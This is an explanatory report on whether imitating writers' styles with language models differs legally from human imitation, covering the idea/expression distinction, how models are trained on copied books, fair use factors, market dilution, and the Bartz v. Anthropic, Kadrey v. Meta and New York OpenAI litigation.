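# Imitation of writers' styles by people and by language models: scale, copyright and authors' earnings

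## Style, protected expression and the two kinds of imitator

A writer's style is the voice, rhythm, diction and subjects that recur in their work. Copyright lets authors control the copying of their texts, but it does not protect their style. Anyone may write short, flat sentences about fishing and war as Ernest Hemingway did and sell the book under their own name, and many people have.

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do this on request. A user asks for a story in the manner of a named novelist and has it in seconds. Several groups of American authors have sued the companies that build the models. If a story in Hemingway's manner is lawful when a person writes it, it takes some explaining why a court might treat the model's version differently. Most of the explanation concerns something that happened long before anyone asked for the story: to build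 the model, the company copied novelists' books. (Hemingway's novels of the 1920s have passed out of copyright in the United States, so a company may copy those too. The dispute concerns his later ones, and the books of every living writer.)

### Why nobody owns a style

Style is free to imitate because of the idea/expression distinction, under which copyright protects the particular way an author has expressed something but not the underlying ideas. Section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act (17 U.S.C. 102(b)) excludes ideas, methods of operation, concepts and principles, among other things. It does not mention style, but courts have in effect added it by treating a style as a kind of idea. *When Style Becomes Substance* (Yi, 2026) reports that American courts have commonly rejected visual artists' claims to broader protection. In *Dave Grossman Designs v. Bortin* (1972), a federal court in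 Illinois gave the example of a Cubist portrait of three women. Picasso may hold the copyright in such a portrait, but any other painter may still paint three women in the Cubist manner, so long as the painter does not copy Picasso's picture.

For writing, the classic statement is Judge Learned Hand's opinion in Nichols v. Universal Pictures (1930), which compared a Broadway play with a film, both about a Jewish and an Irish family whose children marry. Hand observed that any play fits a series of increasingly general descriptions, and that protection stops somewhere along the series. He wrote of that point, "Nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can." He found that the film had taken only the general part of the play. A style falls well toward the general end, since it runs through everything a writer has published and isn't specific to any one page.

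The line between style and protected expression is a little less clear than summaries suggest. In 1987 a judge in the Southern District of New York, the court now hearing the main case against OpenAI, compared a film poster with Saul Steinberg's *New Yorker* cover of the world as seen from Ninth Avenue, and wrote that "style is one ingredient of 'expression'". The poster had also copied the layout and particular buildings, so style alone did not decide the case. In his *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the Northern District of California only assumed for the sake of argument that an author's identifiable style might be copyrightable, and found that he did not need to settle the question. Still, a writer who complained only that someone had borrowed their style would have very little case law to rely on.

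To win a copyright infringement claim, a writer must prove ownership of a valid copyright and copying of original elements of the work, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025). Proving copying means showing that the defendant took something from the work, and that this included enough protected expression to make the two works substantially similar. Two poets who independently write the same line therefore do not infringe each other's copyright. Where a book mixes protected and unprotected elements, courts in New York apply the "more discerning observer" test. Under this test, as described in IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025), the court looks for similarity only in the elements that copyright covers, such as characters, plot and setting, and disregards stock themes and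 abstract ideas.

Judge Sidney Stein applied that test in October 2025 to ChatGPT's summary of George R.R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*. He wrote that a reasonable jury could find the summary substantially similar to the novel because it incorporated the setting, plot and characters; Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein issues opinion denying OpenAI’s motion to dismiss claim* (2025) reprints the passage. He was deciding only whether the authors' claim could go forward, and he relied on two outputs, both about Martin's books, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Can’t Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025). A plot summary can infringe even if it sounds nothing like Martin, while a story in a perfect imitation of his voice does not infringe if its characters and setting are new.

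### How people imitate

People learn to write by imitating other writers, and some go on to imitate for a living. Benjamin Franklin describes in his autobiography how he made brief notes on essays from *The Spectator*, put them away for a few days, rebuilt the essays from the notes and compared his versions with the originals to find his faults. Joan Didion typed out Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how the sentences worked. Critics thought Hemingway's first stories sounded like Sherwood Anderson's, and he responded with a parody of Anderson, *The Torrents of Spring* (1926).

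That book belongs to the tradition of pastiche, open imitation for comedy, homage or practice, for which nobody needs permission. Marcel Proust retold one newspaper scandal, about a man who claimed he could make diamonds, in the styles of Balzac, Flaubert and others. From the late 1970s a Los Angeles bar ran a contest for the best bad imitation of Hemingway.

Continuation novels usually do need permission. After Ian Fleming's death, the owners of James Bond commissioned Kingsley Amis to write a new adventure, *Colonel Sun* (1968), and Robert Jordan's widow chose Brandon Sanderson to finish *The Wheel of Time*. The permission covers the characters and plot, which are protected expression, while the style can be imitated without it. Ghostwritten series use the same arrangement to produce many books. The Stratemeyer Syndicate, which created Nancy Drew, sent outlines to hired writers, paid them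 a flat fee and published the results under the invented name Carolyn Keene, and generations of readers took the work of several writers for the style of one author.

### How a model comes to imitate

A language model's imitation of a writer's style begins with copies of text. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the process. The developer first collects text, mostly from the internet, removes duplicates, converts the words into tokens (numbers standing for words or parts of words) and cuts them into excerpts. For GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, two of its earlier models, OpenAI also used compilations of books from Library Genesis, a pirate library.

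Training a language model on a book involves making many copies of it, which Judge Alsup traced at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Engineers copied each selected book from the company's central library into a training set, made a cleaned copy without headers and page numbers, and then made a tokenized version, which they copied repeatedly during training. The writers suing Anthropic argued that the finished model held a further, compressed copy, and the judge assumed this without deciding it. Anthropic admitted that it would be impractical to estimate the total number of copies.

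The next step is pretraining. The model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which start out random. The training program picks an excerpt and uses the parameters to compute a probability for each possible next word. In OpenAI's example, "drink red wine with", the model might give "chicken" 35% and "beef" 20%. The program compares these probabilities with the word that really comes next and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this cycle millions of times over different excerpts. The process resembles Franklin's exercise of reconstructing a passage, checking it against the original and correcting it.

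A language model can learn a writer's style without being given a definition of style. Parameters that reflect a writer's preference for short words and for "and" over "because" predict that writer's next word better than parameters that do not, so training tends to pick up style along with grammar. How much of this is expression in the legal sense is disputed. OpenAI describes what its models extract as broad statistical patterns that nobody can own. The U.S. Copyright Office rejects the argument that such training is non-expressive. It reasons that training examples can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, long enough to capture how authors choose and arrange words across sentences, paragraphs and whole documents.

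After pretraining, developers train the model further on dialogue so that it answers questions and follows instructions. This post-training lets users ask for a style in ordinary words. OpenAI also trains its models at this stage to refuse requests for copyrighted text.

In prompting, the user types a request and the model writes the story one word at a time, adding each word to the text so far before producing the next. The model's parameters do not change. The user can also paste in sample passages, which the model can draw on along with what it learned in pretraining. These samples presumably matter most for little-read writers, about whom the model learned little in pretraining.

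Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters. Someone, such as the developer or a customer, trains a finished model further on a small chosen set of texts, for instance one novelist's complete works, so that its predictions shift toward that novelist's habits. This requires new copies of those books. One author's work can make up the whole dataset, whereas in pretraining it is a tiny part of billions of documents. Fine-tuning is therefore the machine process closest to deliberate apprenticeship, and the one in which copying is hardest to describe as incidental.

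### Reading, copying and fair use

A court therefore has two acts to judge: copying books to train a model, and producing text with it afterwards. The usual test of substantial similarity applies to the second, and a story that borrows only a writer's style does not infringe under that test. The Authors Guild (2026), the writers' organisation leading the case against OpenAI, reports that the company's head of model writing quality, Tarun Gogineni, described his research mission as getting GPT models to write the last two books of Martin's unfinished series. Those books would need Martin's characters and plot, so they would raise an ordinary infringement question however closely they imitated his style.

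Copyright gives the owner exclusive rights to reproduce, adapt, distribute, perform and display a work, but not to read it. Someone who reads all of Hemingway and remembers it has made no copy in the legal sense, because a copy must be fixed in a physical object. A developer, however, cannot train a language model on a novel without making copies, and the Copyright Office finds that assembling a training set "clearly implicate[s]" the right of reproduction.

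The contrast is more between reading and copying, though, than between people and machines. Didion made copies at her typewriter, but few that anyone would sue over. A student who downloads a pirated novel to study it also makes a copy. The Copyright Office says fair use would not excuse a student who copied every book in the library to get an education. Judge Alsup drew the opposite lesson from the comparison with people. He said readers may have to pay to get a book, but charging them each time they draw on it to write something new would be "unthinkable".

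This is why the American dispute runs through the training copies even when every output is lawful. The developers' main defence is fair use, which excuses some unlicensed copying and which the defendant has to prove. Section 107 of the Copyright Act names four factors for courts to weigh:

- The first is the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial; copying for a new purpose, or with a different character, is "transformative" and favours the defendant.
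- The second is the nature of the copied work, and courts guard novels more closely than factual writing.
- The third is how much of the work the defendant took, and how important that part was, relative to the whole.
- The fourth is the effect of the use on the market for the copied work, or on its value.

The first and fourth fair use factors are the most disputed. Judge Alsup held in Bartz v. Anthropic that training was transformative and fair. In Kadrey v. Meta, decided that month in the same court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the judge wrote that harm to the market matters more than the purpose of the copying. Everyone agrees that the fourth factor covers direct substitution, meaning sales lost because people use a copy or close equivalent in place of the original. The theory of market dilution is contested. It holds that a mass of new works that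 do not themselves infringe can also count if they crowd out the books the model learned from. This theory makes style relevant to a copyright case that seemed to have excluded it, because an author who cannot object to the imitations themselves can still argue that they make the copying done to train the model unfair.

### Four things "scale" can mean

Much of the argument over machine imitation is an argument about scale, and people use the word for at least four different quantities.

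One difference between human imitators and language models is the number of works copied in training. Publicly disclosed training sets grew from 2 trillion tokens in 2023 to roughly 18 trillion by late 2024, according to Microsoft's *Memorandum of Law In Support Of Motion For Summary Judgment* (2026). At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 100,000 years to read 18 trillion tokens without sleeping. Most of that text is not books, but Anthropic downloaded over seven million pirated copies of books. Someone who reads a book a week for sixty years reads about 3,100 and copies none of them.

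Another is the number of texts produced, which people can partly match if they work in an organisation. The Stratemeyer Syndicate turned out hundreds of children's novels, and a publisher that hired enough ghostwriters could produce many imitations of one bestseller, though it would have to pay for each of them.

The third quantity is the cost per text. A ghostwriter's fee has to cover weeks of work, so it can be low but never close to zero. ChatGPT is free to use.

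The last is the number of people able to produce such texts. Writing good pastiche takes a good ear and a lot of practice. A pasticheur can teach the skill, but each pupil still has to learn it. More than a billion people use OpenAI's models. Yi's main worry about visual artists is that copying a style, which was always possible, now takes only a short prompt.

A human imitator can partly reach the second kind of scale by spending money and hiring staff, but falls far short on the other three. The four kinds also differ in whose conduct they describe. The number of works copied reflects what the developer did before anyone used the model. The other three describe what users can do afterwards, and they enter fair use mainly through the fourth factor. The number of works copied is hard to place in the statute because the third factor compares what the defendant took with "the copyrighted work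 as a whole", one work at a time, so it makes no difference to an author's claim under that factor whether the company copied one other book or seven million.

### Where the New York case stands

The case most likely to test these points is In re OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation, before Judge Stein in Manhattan. The Authors Guild and more than a dozen authors sued in September 2023, the *New York Times* sued in December, and in April 2025 the federal courts combined these and similar suits. The authors suing include Jonathan Franzen, John Grisham, Jodi Picoult and Martin. The case involves 212 books, most of them fiction, and models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, all much less advanced than those OpenAI now sells.

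On 4 September 2026 both sides in the authors' case moved for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The authors ask the judge to reject the fair use defense and hold that OpenAI and Microsoft infringed by pirating the books, copying them for training and trading them between the two companies. For the purposes of its own motion, OpenAI does not dispute that it used at least one of the books to pretrain some of its models, but it argues that the use was fair. The newspapers' case is on the same timetable, and the *Times* argued in its motion that the defendants had copied its work at scale to build commercial substitutes, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026).

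The federal government supported the developers in a statement of interest filed in early September (United States, 2026). It addressed the *Times* suit but noted that its arguments apply similarly to the book authors. The law professor Matthew Sag describes the government's approach as separating training from any infringing outputs that come later. The federal Copyright Office had been more cautious, and its report was still awaiting formal publication that month, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* (2026).

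Outsiders filed an unusually large number of friend-of-the-court briefs. Albanese (2026), in *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI Draws More than 50 (Very Illuminating) Amicus*, counts 52 by the 30 October deadline, of which 26 supported the plaintiffs, 18 the defendants and eight neither. He also reports that in October Judge Stein struck from the evidence a study suggesting that AI books were displacing human-written ones. OpenAI had alleged an undisclosed conflict over the study's funding, which its author denies, and the plaintiffs did not oppose the motion. On 6 November the judge approved 56 briefs, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. Writers' groups took different sides, with PEN America and the Writers Guilds backing the plaintiffs and the Authors Alliance backing OpenAI and Microsoft.

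Briefing finished in November. According to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026), the court still has to schedule a hearing, after which it will issue a decision. As of early December 2026, there was no public report of a hearing date or a ruling.

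## The view that imitating a style is lawful at any scale

The AI companies, some copyright professors, some digital-rights groups and the current US government hold that imitating a style is lawful at any scale. On this view, if one person may write a story in Hemingway's manner, so may a million people, whether they use typewriters or ChatGPT. Judge Alsup gave its best-known statement in Bartz v. Anthropic, which he decided on 23 June 2025.

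### Schoolchildren and pirated books

The authors in that case did not claim that Claude had ever given a user a copy of their books, and Anthropic ran filtering software to prevent it. On market harm, they argued that a model trained on their books would lead to a flood of new ones. *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), a note on the case by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, quotes the judge's reply. He wrote that the authors might as well complain that "training schoolchildren to write well would result in an explosion of competing works". He said this was "not the kind of competitive or creative displacement that concerns the Copyright Act", because Congress wrote the Act to encourage new works, not to protect authors from competition.

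Alsup's comparison with schooling fits one kind of scale, the number of people able to write. Mass schooling is probably the nearest precedent for what language models have done to that number. It took the number from a minority to nearly everybody within a few generations, and nobody seems to have proposed that writers studied in school should collect a share of what pupils later earned from writing. The comparison fits other kinds of scale less well. A well-taught adult still needs months to write a novel, so schooling did little to reduce the cost of each text. Schools also buy their books, while developers copy them. The Copyright Alliance, in *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message*, called the comparison absurd, given the speed and scale of generative AI, and Judge Vincent Chhabria rejected it in Kadrey v. Meta, two days after Alsup made it.

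Competition is relevant only to the fourth fair-use factor. On the purpose of the copying, Alsup found the training "quintessentially transformative". He compared the model to an aspiring writer who studies other people's books to write something different. The nature of the works counted against Anthropic, because the company had chosen the books for the quality of their writing. The amount copied counted in its favour even though it had copied whole books, because a model needs billions of words and none of the copied text reached the public.

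The authors also argued that Anthropic had deprived them of licence fees for training. Alsup accepted that a market in such licences could develop, but held that the Copyright Act did not entitle authors to it. The Authors Guild objected in *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case* that the market already existed and that Alsup had not explained why authors should lose it.

Anthropic had also downloaded pirated books, including Books3, a collection of about 196,000 unauthorised copies, and at least five million books from Library Genesis. It kept them in a central library, even those it had decided never to use for training. It also bought print books in bulk, mostly second-hand, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Alsup held that fair use covered the scanned books, because Anthropic had paid for each one and only changed its format, but not the pirated books. All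 four fair use factors weighed against the company on the pirated books, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the case, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*. Each download had replaced a sale. Alsup thought the market for books would not survive if companies could steal books they might have bought and justify it with a loose plan to do something transformative later. He left the damages for a trial, which Anthropic avoided by settling.

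Anthropic argued that it had copied the books for one purpose, training. When the company asked Alsup that August to pause the case, he quoted a concession its own lawyer had made at the hearing: "You can't just bless yourself by saying I have a research purpose" (Alsup, 2025). The lawyer had suggested asking, among other things, whether the person kept the copy afterwards, and Anthropic had kept its copies. Alsup's reasoning does not depend on scale, since under it one stolen novel kept on a hard drive would have no better excuse than seven million.

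The treatment of piracy matters in New York because OpenAI also took books from Library Genesis. OpenAI argues that the downloading was part of a single transformative use, so it is in effect asking Judge Stein to follow Bartz on training but not on piracy. Edward Lee, a law professor and one of the most persistent critics of market dilution, told a Senate hearing that he too disagreed with Alsup about the pirated books, and with Chhabria about dilution, and advised Congress to wait for the courts (Lee, 2025).

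### The argument step by step

Taken apart, the argument has four steps:

1. A story that a user gets from a model in some writer's style is lawful, so long as it takes none of that writer's protected expression.
2. Adding up lawful stories does not produce an unlawful one, so a million are as lawful as one.
3. Copyright covers an author's works. It does not cover a genre or a share of the market.
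4. The sales an author loses to such stories are therefore not a harm that the fourth factor counts, however many they are.

People who hold this view concede that a model sometimes reproduces passages from the books it was trained on, and they would let courts judge those outputs case by case. OpenAI says such passages appear in no more than 0.00007% of ChatGPT conversation logs, typically a few dozen words at a time. That figure covers text from the plaintiffs' books, not borrowed plots or characters, which were the issue when Judge Stein let the claim over *A Game of Thrones* go forward.

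The claim that a million lawful acts must together be lawful is false as a general principle. One person fishing a lake does no harm, but ten thousand can empty it, and competition law forbids a monopolist to do some things that a corner shop may do. Fair use law also considers scale. In Campbell v. Acuff-Rose (1994), a case about a rap group's parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman", the Supreme Court told courts to consider what would happen to the market if conduct like the defendant's became "unrestricted and widespread". In a footnote to its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice accepts that this question can matter but says the competition must still come from substitutes that resemble the original in its protected expression. On that reading, a court may add up only the harms that copyright recognises, and if one lawful story does no such harm, a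 million do none either. The argument about scale therefore depends on the claim that copyright gives an author no share of the market to defend.

People who hold this view have good authority for that claim. The Supreme Court held in Campbell that a parody that kills demand for the original does no harm that copyright law recognizes. In Authors Guild v. Google (2015), the case about Google's searchable scans of library books, the Second Circuit accepted that the search results might cause authors "some loss of sales", but it counted only losses that came from the protected part of a book. The Second Circuit's rulings bind Judge Stein. *Brief of Amici Curiae Copyright Law Professors* (Lee and Tushnet, 2026) adds a recent example from California. The heirs of the journalist whose magazine article inspired *Top Gun* sued over the sequel, and the Ninth Circuit found that the film and the article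 shared only elements that copyright doesn't protect.

Advocates apply the same reasoning to AI-written fiction. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital-rights group, argued in a music publishers' suit against Anthropic that dilution is not a harm copyright law recognises. In the New York litigation against OpenAI, it gave the example of readers who buy AI-assisted romances instead of Julia Quinn's *Bridgerton* novels. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) quotes the group's conclusion that Quinn "has no right under copyright law" to keep the competing books off the market.

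No earlier court had faced quite this situation, though. The parody and the song in Campbell appealed to different tastes, and Google's users got search results, not new books. In both cases the judges considered what one defendant had made from the original. Lee and Tushnet correctly point out that, as of April 2026, no federal court had rejected a fair use defence because of dilution, but hardly anyone had asked a court to do so before 2025.

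### The Justice Department and the Copyright Office's draft

The government filed its statement of interest in the New York litigation on 1 September 2026. The Justice Department can use such a filing, without the court's permission, to give the government's view in a lawsuit to which it is not a party. Sag (2026), in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, notes that the judge is free to ignore it. Lowenstein Sandler describe the filing as apparently the government's first direct intervention in the AI training cases.

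Part of the Department of Justice's filing concerns industrial policy. The department says the country needs a strong AI industry for its economy and security, and that a duty to pay for training texts would favour the largest technology companies, which could afford the fees, and old media companies, which would collect them. In the legal part, it calls Judge Chhabria's discussion of dilution in Kadrey "deeply flawed". It objects that he treated training and the model's later outputs as one continuous use and counted any book in the same genre as a substitute, without briefing from the parties. Sag stresses that Chhabria ruled for Meta, so the passage was dicta, meaning remarks that did not decide the case and do not bind other judges.

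The other target is the Copyright Office's draft report of May 2025, which endorsed dilution in about three pages while conceding that this was "uncharted territory". The Justice Department calls the reasoning "threadbare" and wants the court to give the passage no deference, citing a 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended judges' practice of deferring to agencies on the meaning of a statute. The dispute is partly political. President Trump dismissed the head of the Copyright Office, Shira Perlmutter, shortly after the draft came out, and she was still challenging her removal when the department filed.

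Lee and Tushnet's complaints are more specific. They say the Office never considered whether the harm was of a kind that fair use cases recognise. They also say it ignored the constitutional problem, although it had insisted in a 2019 report on authors' moral rights that any change in the law must comply with the First Amendment. These are fair criticisms of a short passage, but they do not show that the Office was wrong. Judge Stein owes the Justice Department's reading of the statute no more deference than he owes the Office's.

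### The Constitution

Lee and Tushnet's first constitutional argument rests on Article I, which lets Congress give authors exclusive rights in "their respective writings". They argue that a genre is nobody's writing, since no author originated the romance or the murder mystery, so Congress could not give anyone a right over it. A court that denied fair use because of competition within a genre would, they argue, be granting such a right indirectly.

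The difficulty with this view is that the authors in these cases claim rights in their own books, which the developers copied, and not in the murder mystery as a genre. Courts consider evidence about competing mysteries only when deciding whether to excuse the copying, and at that stage they consider many other things an author does not own, such as whether the copyist made money.

The First Amendment argument rests on Eldred v. Ashcroft (2003), in which the Supreme Court said that copyright law needs no separate free-speech review as long as Congress leaves its "traditional contours" alone. Those contours include fair use and the rule that copyright doesn't protect ideas. Lee and Tushnet say the dilution theory would alter both, so the ordinary tests for restrictions on speech would apply, and they think the theory would fail those tests. It would single out speech by content, because the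 alleged harm comes only from works of a certain kind, such as song lyrics. It would also single out speakers, because a songwriter who drafts a lyric with Claude would add to the harm, while one who writes the same sort of lyric in a notebook would not.

Such a rule would need a compelling justification to survive, and Lee and Tushnet find the evidence of harm speculative. They quote a Universal Music executive who told investors in March 2026 that there was "no material dilution" of the company's revenues, though this is evidence about music streaming and only weak evidence about novels.

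The Supreme Court has been slow to find that a copyright rule alters the traditional contours of copyright. In Eldred it upheld a law that gave existing copyrights another twenty years, and in Golan v. Holder (2012) it upheld one that restored copyright to foreign works that had been free to use. A ruling for the authors would also apply to the developer, for its copying, and would leave users free to write whatever they liked. Lee and Tushnet reply that an injunction against a model takes the tool away from everyone who uses it lawfully. That is a serious objection to injunctions but a weaker one to damages. The argument may matter most as a reason for caution. When a statute has two plausible readings and one raises a serious constitutional doubt, judges often choose the other, and the Copyright Act does not mention dilution.

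### What a rule for machines might do to people

The Authors Alliance, which speaks for writers who want their work to circulate widely, has the more practical worry that a dilution rule could also be applied to human authors, who need fair use when they build on other authors' books. In a passage of its New York brief that Kang quotes, it grants that dilution may look like an AI-specific answer to an AI-specific problem of scale, but warns that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it".

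The Justice Department makes the point with the example of Joan Didion, who typed out Hemingway's stories. It argues that if learning from a text and writing afterwards were a single use, Didion would have owed Hemingway something every time she published, because her books competed on the literary market. The argument works well against a theory that counts any competition from anyone who learned by copying, but poorly against dilution, which depends on volume. Didion wrote roughly one book every few years, and no judge could have found that she was flooding the market for Hemingway's work.

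The risk is more serious in cases that fall between Didion and ChatGPT. A publisher might scan a shelf of bestselling thrillers for a team of ghostwriters to study, then publish two hundred non-infringing thrillers a year. Section 107 lists the same four factors for every defendant, so if the bestsellers' authors sued over the scans, they could cite a ruling that lawful competition counts under the fourth factor. Novelists who draft with a model are even more exposed, because their books are among the works that dilution treats as harmful. The report later considers whether anyone could draft a rule that leaves human writers alone.

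### More books

The remaining argument is that readers benefit. The Second Circuit wrote in the Google Books case that copyright's "ultimate, primary intended beneficiary is the public", and in Google v. Oracle (2021) the Supreme Court said that the fourth fair use factor can take account of the public benefits of the copying. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the technology industry group Chamber of Progress (2026) argue that copyright exists to inhibit infringement, "not creative competition", and that the law encourages new works that do not infringe. On this view, if models help people write thousands of romances that readers enjoy, the public has gained, even if established romance novelists sell fewer books.

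Facts could overturn this ground more easily than any of the others. Extra titles help only if readers want them and can find the good ones. If falling incomes lead novelists to quit, the public may lose books that it would have valued more than the ones it gained. The Justice Department's examples don't help much with fiction. The department mentions *New York Times* writers using models to plan and edit articles, and a former physics teacher who used one in writing a critique of the newspaper's reporting on data centres.

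Lee and Tushnet rely on historical examples. John Philip Sousa feared that the phonograph would destroy music, and the painter Paul Delaroche supposedly responded to photography by declaring painting dead. Both arts survived, but most people who painted portrait miniatures for a living went out of business. An author who sues OpenAI is more likely to be worried about losing a livelihood as they did than about whether literature will survive.

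### From lawful stories to lawful copies

These arguments all concern the model's outputs, but the main claim against OpenAI concerns the material used to train it. Even if every story that ChatGPT writes in a novelist's style is lawful, OpenAI still needs a separate defence for copying the novels. In Bartz, nobody challenged Claude's outputs, and Anthropic still lost on the pirated library.

Holders of this view answer with cases on intermediate copying, in which a company copies a protected work on the way to making something else. In Sega v. Accolade (1992), Accolade had copied Sega's code to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. The Ninth Circuit found fair use, although Accolade wanted to sell games that competed with Sega's. In 2000 the same court ruled for Connectix, which had copied Sony's software to build a program that played PlayStation games on ordinary computers.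 Courts also allowed Google to copy millions of entire books to make them searchable. In each case the public got something new and little or none of the copied expression. Sag, who has defended these cases since 2009, calls such copying non-expressive use. He says the Justice Department's argument matches this principle without using the name.

Sega is the most useful of these cases for people who hold this view, because Accolade made its copies in order to compete. But Accolade wanted the technical requirements for running a game on the console, which copyright does not protect. Alsup noted this about both game cases, and also that the defendants had bought the cartridges they copied. He found that Anthropic chose its books for their expressive qualities. The analogy with Accolade holds if a model learns only general patterns that nobody owns from a novel, but it is much weaker if the model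 also retains some of the author's particular expression. Settling which is true requires evidence about the models that is not in any of these precedents.

The other answer is to judge each use separately. In Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith (2023), about Warhol's silkscreens of the singer Prince, the Supreme Court judged only the licensing of one picture for a magazine cover and expressed no opinion on whether Warhol was entitled to make the series. The Justice Department applies this to language models by treating training as one use and each output as another, so it considers any harm from the outputs "simply not relevant" to whether the training was fair.

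But the benefits come from the outputs too. A few pages later, the department counts the stories, songs and film scripts that people will write with the models as public benefits of training. Lee's *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* (2025) has the same asymmetry. It argues that training is more transformative because it lets people generate new works, but also that courts should analyse the outputs separately. A court that kept training and outputs fully apart would have to ignore the benefits of the outputs as well as the harm, and would weigh the copying of millions of books against a model that nobody had yet used.

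People who hold this view would do better to give up the separation. They could let outputs count on both sides, with new writing weighing for the developer and infringing writing against it, and say that lawful competition never weighs against the developer because no author had a right to those sales. That position is coherent and close to the point of Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren. But it makes their whole case depend on limiting the fourth factor to substitutes that take protected expression. That limit comes from case law, while section 107 itself refers only to the effect of the use on the potential market for the work or its value. Even with that limit, the developer would not win automatically. Lee, who firmly defends AI training, says that a transformative purpose does not settle the matter, and that courts must still weigh the commercial nature of the use and any harm the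 law does recognise on the evidence in each lawsuit.

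## The view that scale makes the copying behind machine imitation unlawful

Two days after Judge Alsup compared Anthropic's training to the education of schoolchildren, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court came to nearly the opposite conclusion about what language models do to authors. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Chhabria, 2025), he wrote that copying protected works to train generative models without permission will be illegal in most cases, because the finished models make possible a flood of competing books, songs and articles. He still ruled for Meta, because the authors who sued had hardly mentioned this competition.

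Under this theory, the developer's copying of a writer's books to build the model becomes unlawful, but the theory does not ban machine imitation. A person who asks a chatbot for a spy novel in that writer's manner breaks no copyright law, and neither does a person who sells the result.

### Meta's books and Alsup's schoolchildren

The thirteen plaintiffs, who included the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelists Junot Díaz and Andrew Sean Greer, sued over Llama, Meta's family of language models. Meta had first tried to license books, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. The talks went badly. Individual authors, rather than publishers, generally held the right to license their books for training, and no organisation sold licences on the authors' behalf. After the matter was escalated to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, Meta decided to train on books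 from Library Genesis, and it later also downloaded a larger pirate collection. The two collections contained at least 666 copies of the plaintiffs' books.

Chhabria accepted much of Meta's case. He found the training highly transformative, and he was more lenient than Alsup about the piracy because he judged the downloads by their eventual purpose. But he rejected Alsup's comparison of training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write, saying that using books to teach children is "not remotely like" using them to build a product with which one person can generate countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the usual time.

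That reply is right that schooling barely changed the cost per text, but it doesn't address Alsup's main point, which was that copyright law does not treat competition from new works as a harm. If that is so, the amount of competition makes no difference. Chhabria's answer to this point is based on the purpose of copyright.

Chhabria also considered a gentler comparison, in which a professor copies a book for a student who goes on to do great things with it. He wrote that the professor helps one student, while Meta built a tool that anybody can use and that could multiply creative expression. The tool's wide reach counted in Meta's favour under the first fair use factor but against it under the fourth, because so many more people can now produce texts. Meta also showed that a model learns more from a whole book than from half of one, which justified copying whole books under the third factor.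 Chhabria noted that the same evidence made the model look like a stronger competitor to the books it had learned from.

### Three ways a book can lose money

Chhabria thought authors might argue in at least three ways that training harms the market for their books.

One argument is that if the model reproduced a novel, or generated something similar enough to infringe, users would not need to buy the book. The argument failed on the evidence. Meta had trained Llama not to repeat its training text, and Meta's expert, using prompts designed to make it do so, never extracted more than 50 tokens from any of the plaintiffs' books. The plaintiffs' expert did no better. In the Google Books case, the Second Circuit had allowed a search tool that showed users as much as 16% of a book in scattered snippets.

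Another is the loss of licence fees, on which the authors spent nearly all their effort. The two sides argued over whether a market in training licences existed, but Chhabria held that it didn't matter. Anyone who copies a work without paying deprives its owner of the fee for that copying, so a judge who counted the fee as harm would find harm in every fair use case. To avoid this circularity, he followed earlier rulings that lost fees for a transformative use do not count.

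The remaining argument is dilution, which he called "far more promising". Even if a model never reproduces a book, it can help people write other books on the same subject or in the same genre, which compete with the original for buyers. One name he used for this harm, indirect substitution, comes from an article in which Matthew Sag argued that such harm should not count.

### How the copying loses its excuse

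If a developer copies several hundred thousand books to train a model, including a romance novel by a writer with a modest following, the copying infringes copyright unless it is fair use. Meta did not dispute this.

Under the fourth factor, Chhabria followed the Supreme Court's decision in Campbell and considered what would happen to the market if everyone were free to do what the defendant did. He thought this was the key question in virtually every fair use case. The answer depends a lot on how the judge describes the defendant's conduct. The Justice Department would have judges look at training alone, which takes no sales from anyone until somebody uses the model. Chhabria looked at training together with what people can do with the model afterwards.

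Chhabria assumed that people can use language models, or soon will be able to, to write books in much less time and with much less creativity than an author needs. Thousands of users can then each publish dozens of romances a year. Some readers who would have bought the novelist's book buy one of those instead, and others never come across hers because the online shops are so full. Chhabria mentioned both effects, and I suspect from his examples that crowding matters more to a writer whom few readers search for by name.

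He then limited the harm that counts. In his view, a judge should compare the novelist's sales with what they would have been if developers had built models without copyrighted books, not if language models didn't exist. Chhabria thought that models built without those books would write worse, since the evidence in the case suggested that training on books makes models more creative and better at long texts.

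If the novelist expects to sell fewer books, she has less reason to write another. Chhabria held that copyright law aims "above all else" to preserve that incentive, so a large enough loss of sales can outweigh even a highly transformative purpose. The developer would then have no fair use defense for copying her novel.

Chhabria wrote that a developer who loses on fair use will often have to buy a licence, and will have to stop copying only if it cannot or will not pay. He called the suggestion that such rulings would halt the technology "ridiculous", given that Meta expected between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion in revenue from generative AI over ten years. He expected a market in licences to appear quickly if developers had to choose between paying for books and doing without them.

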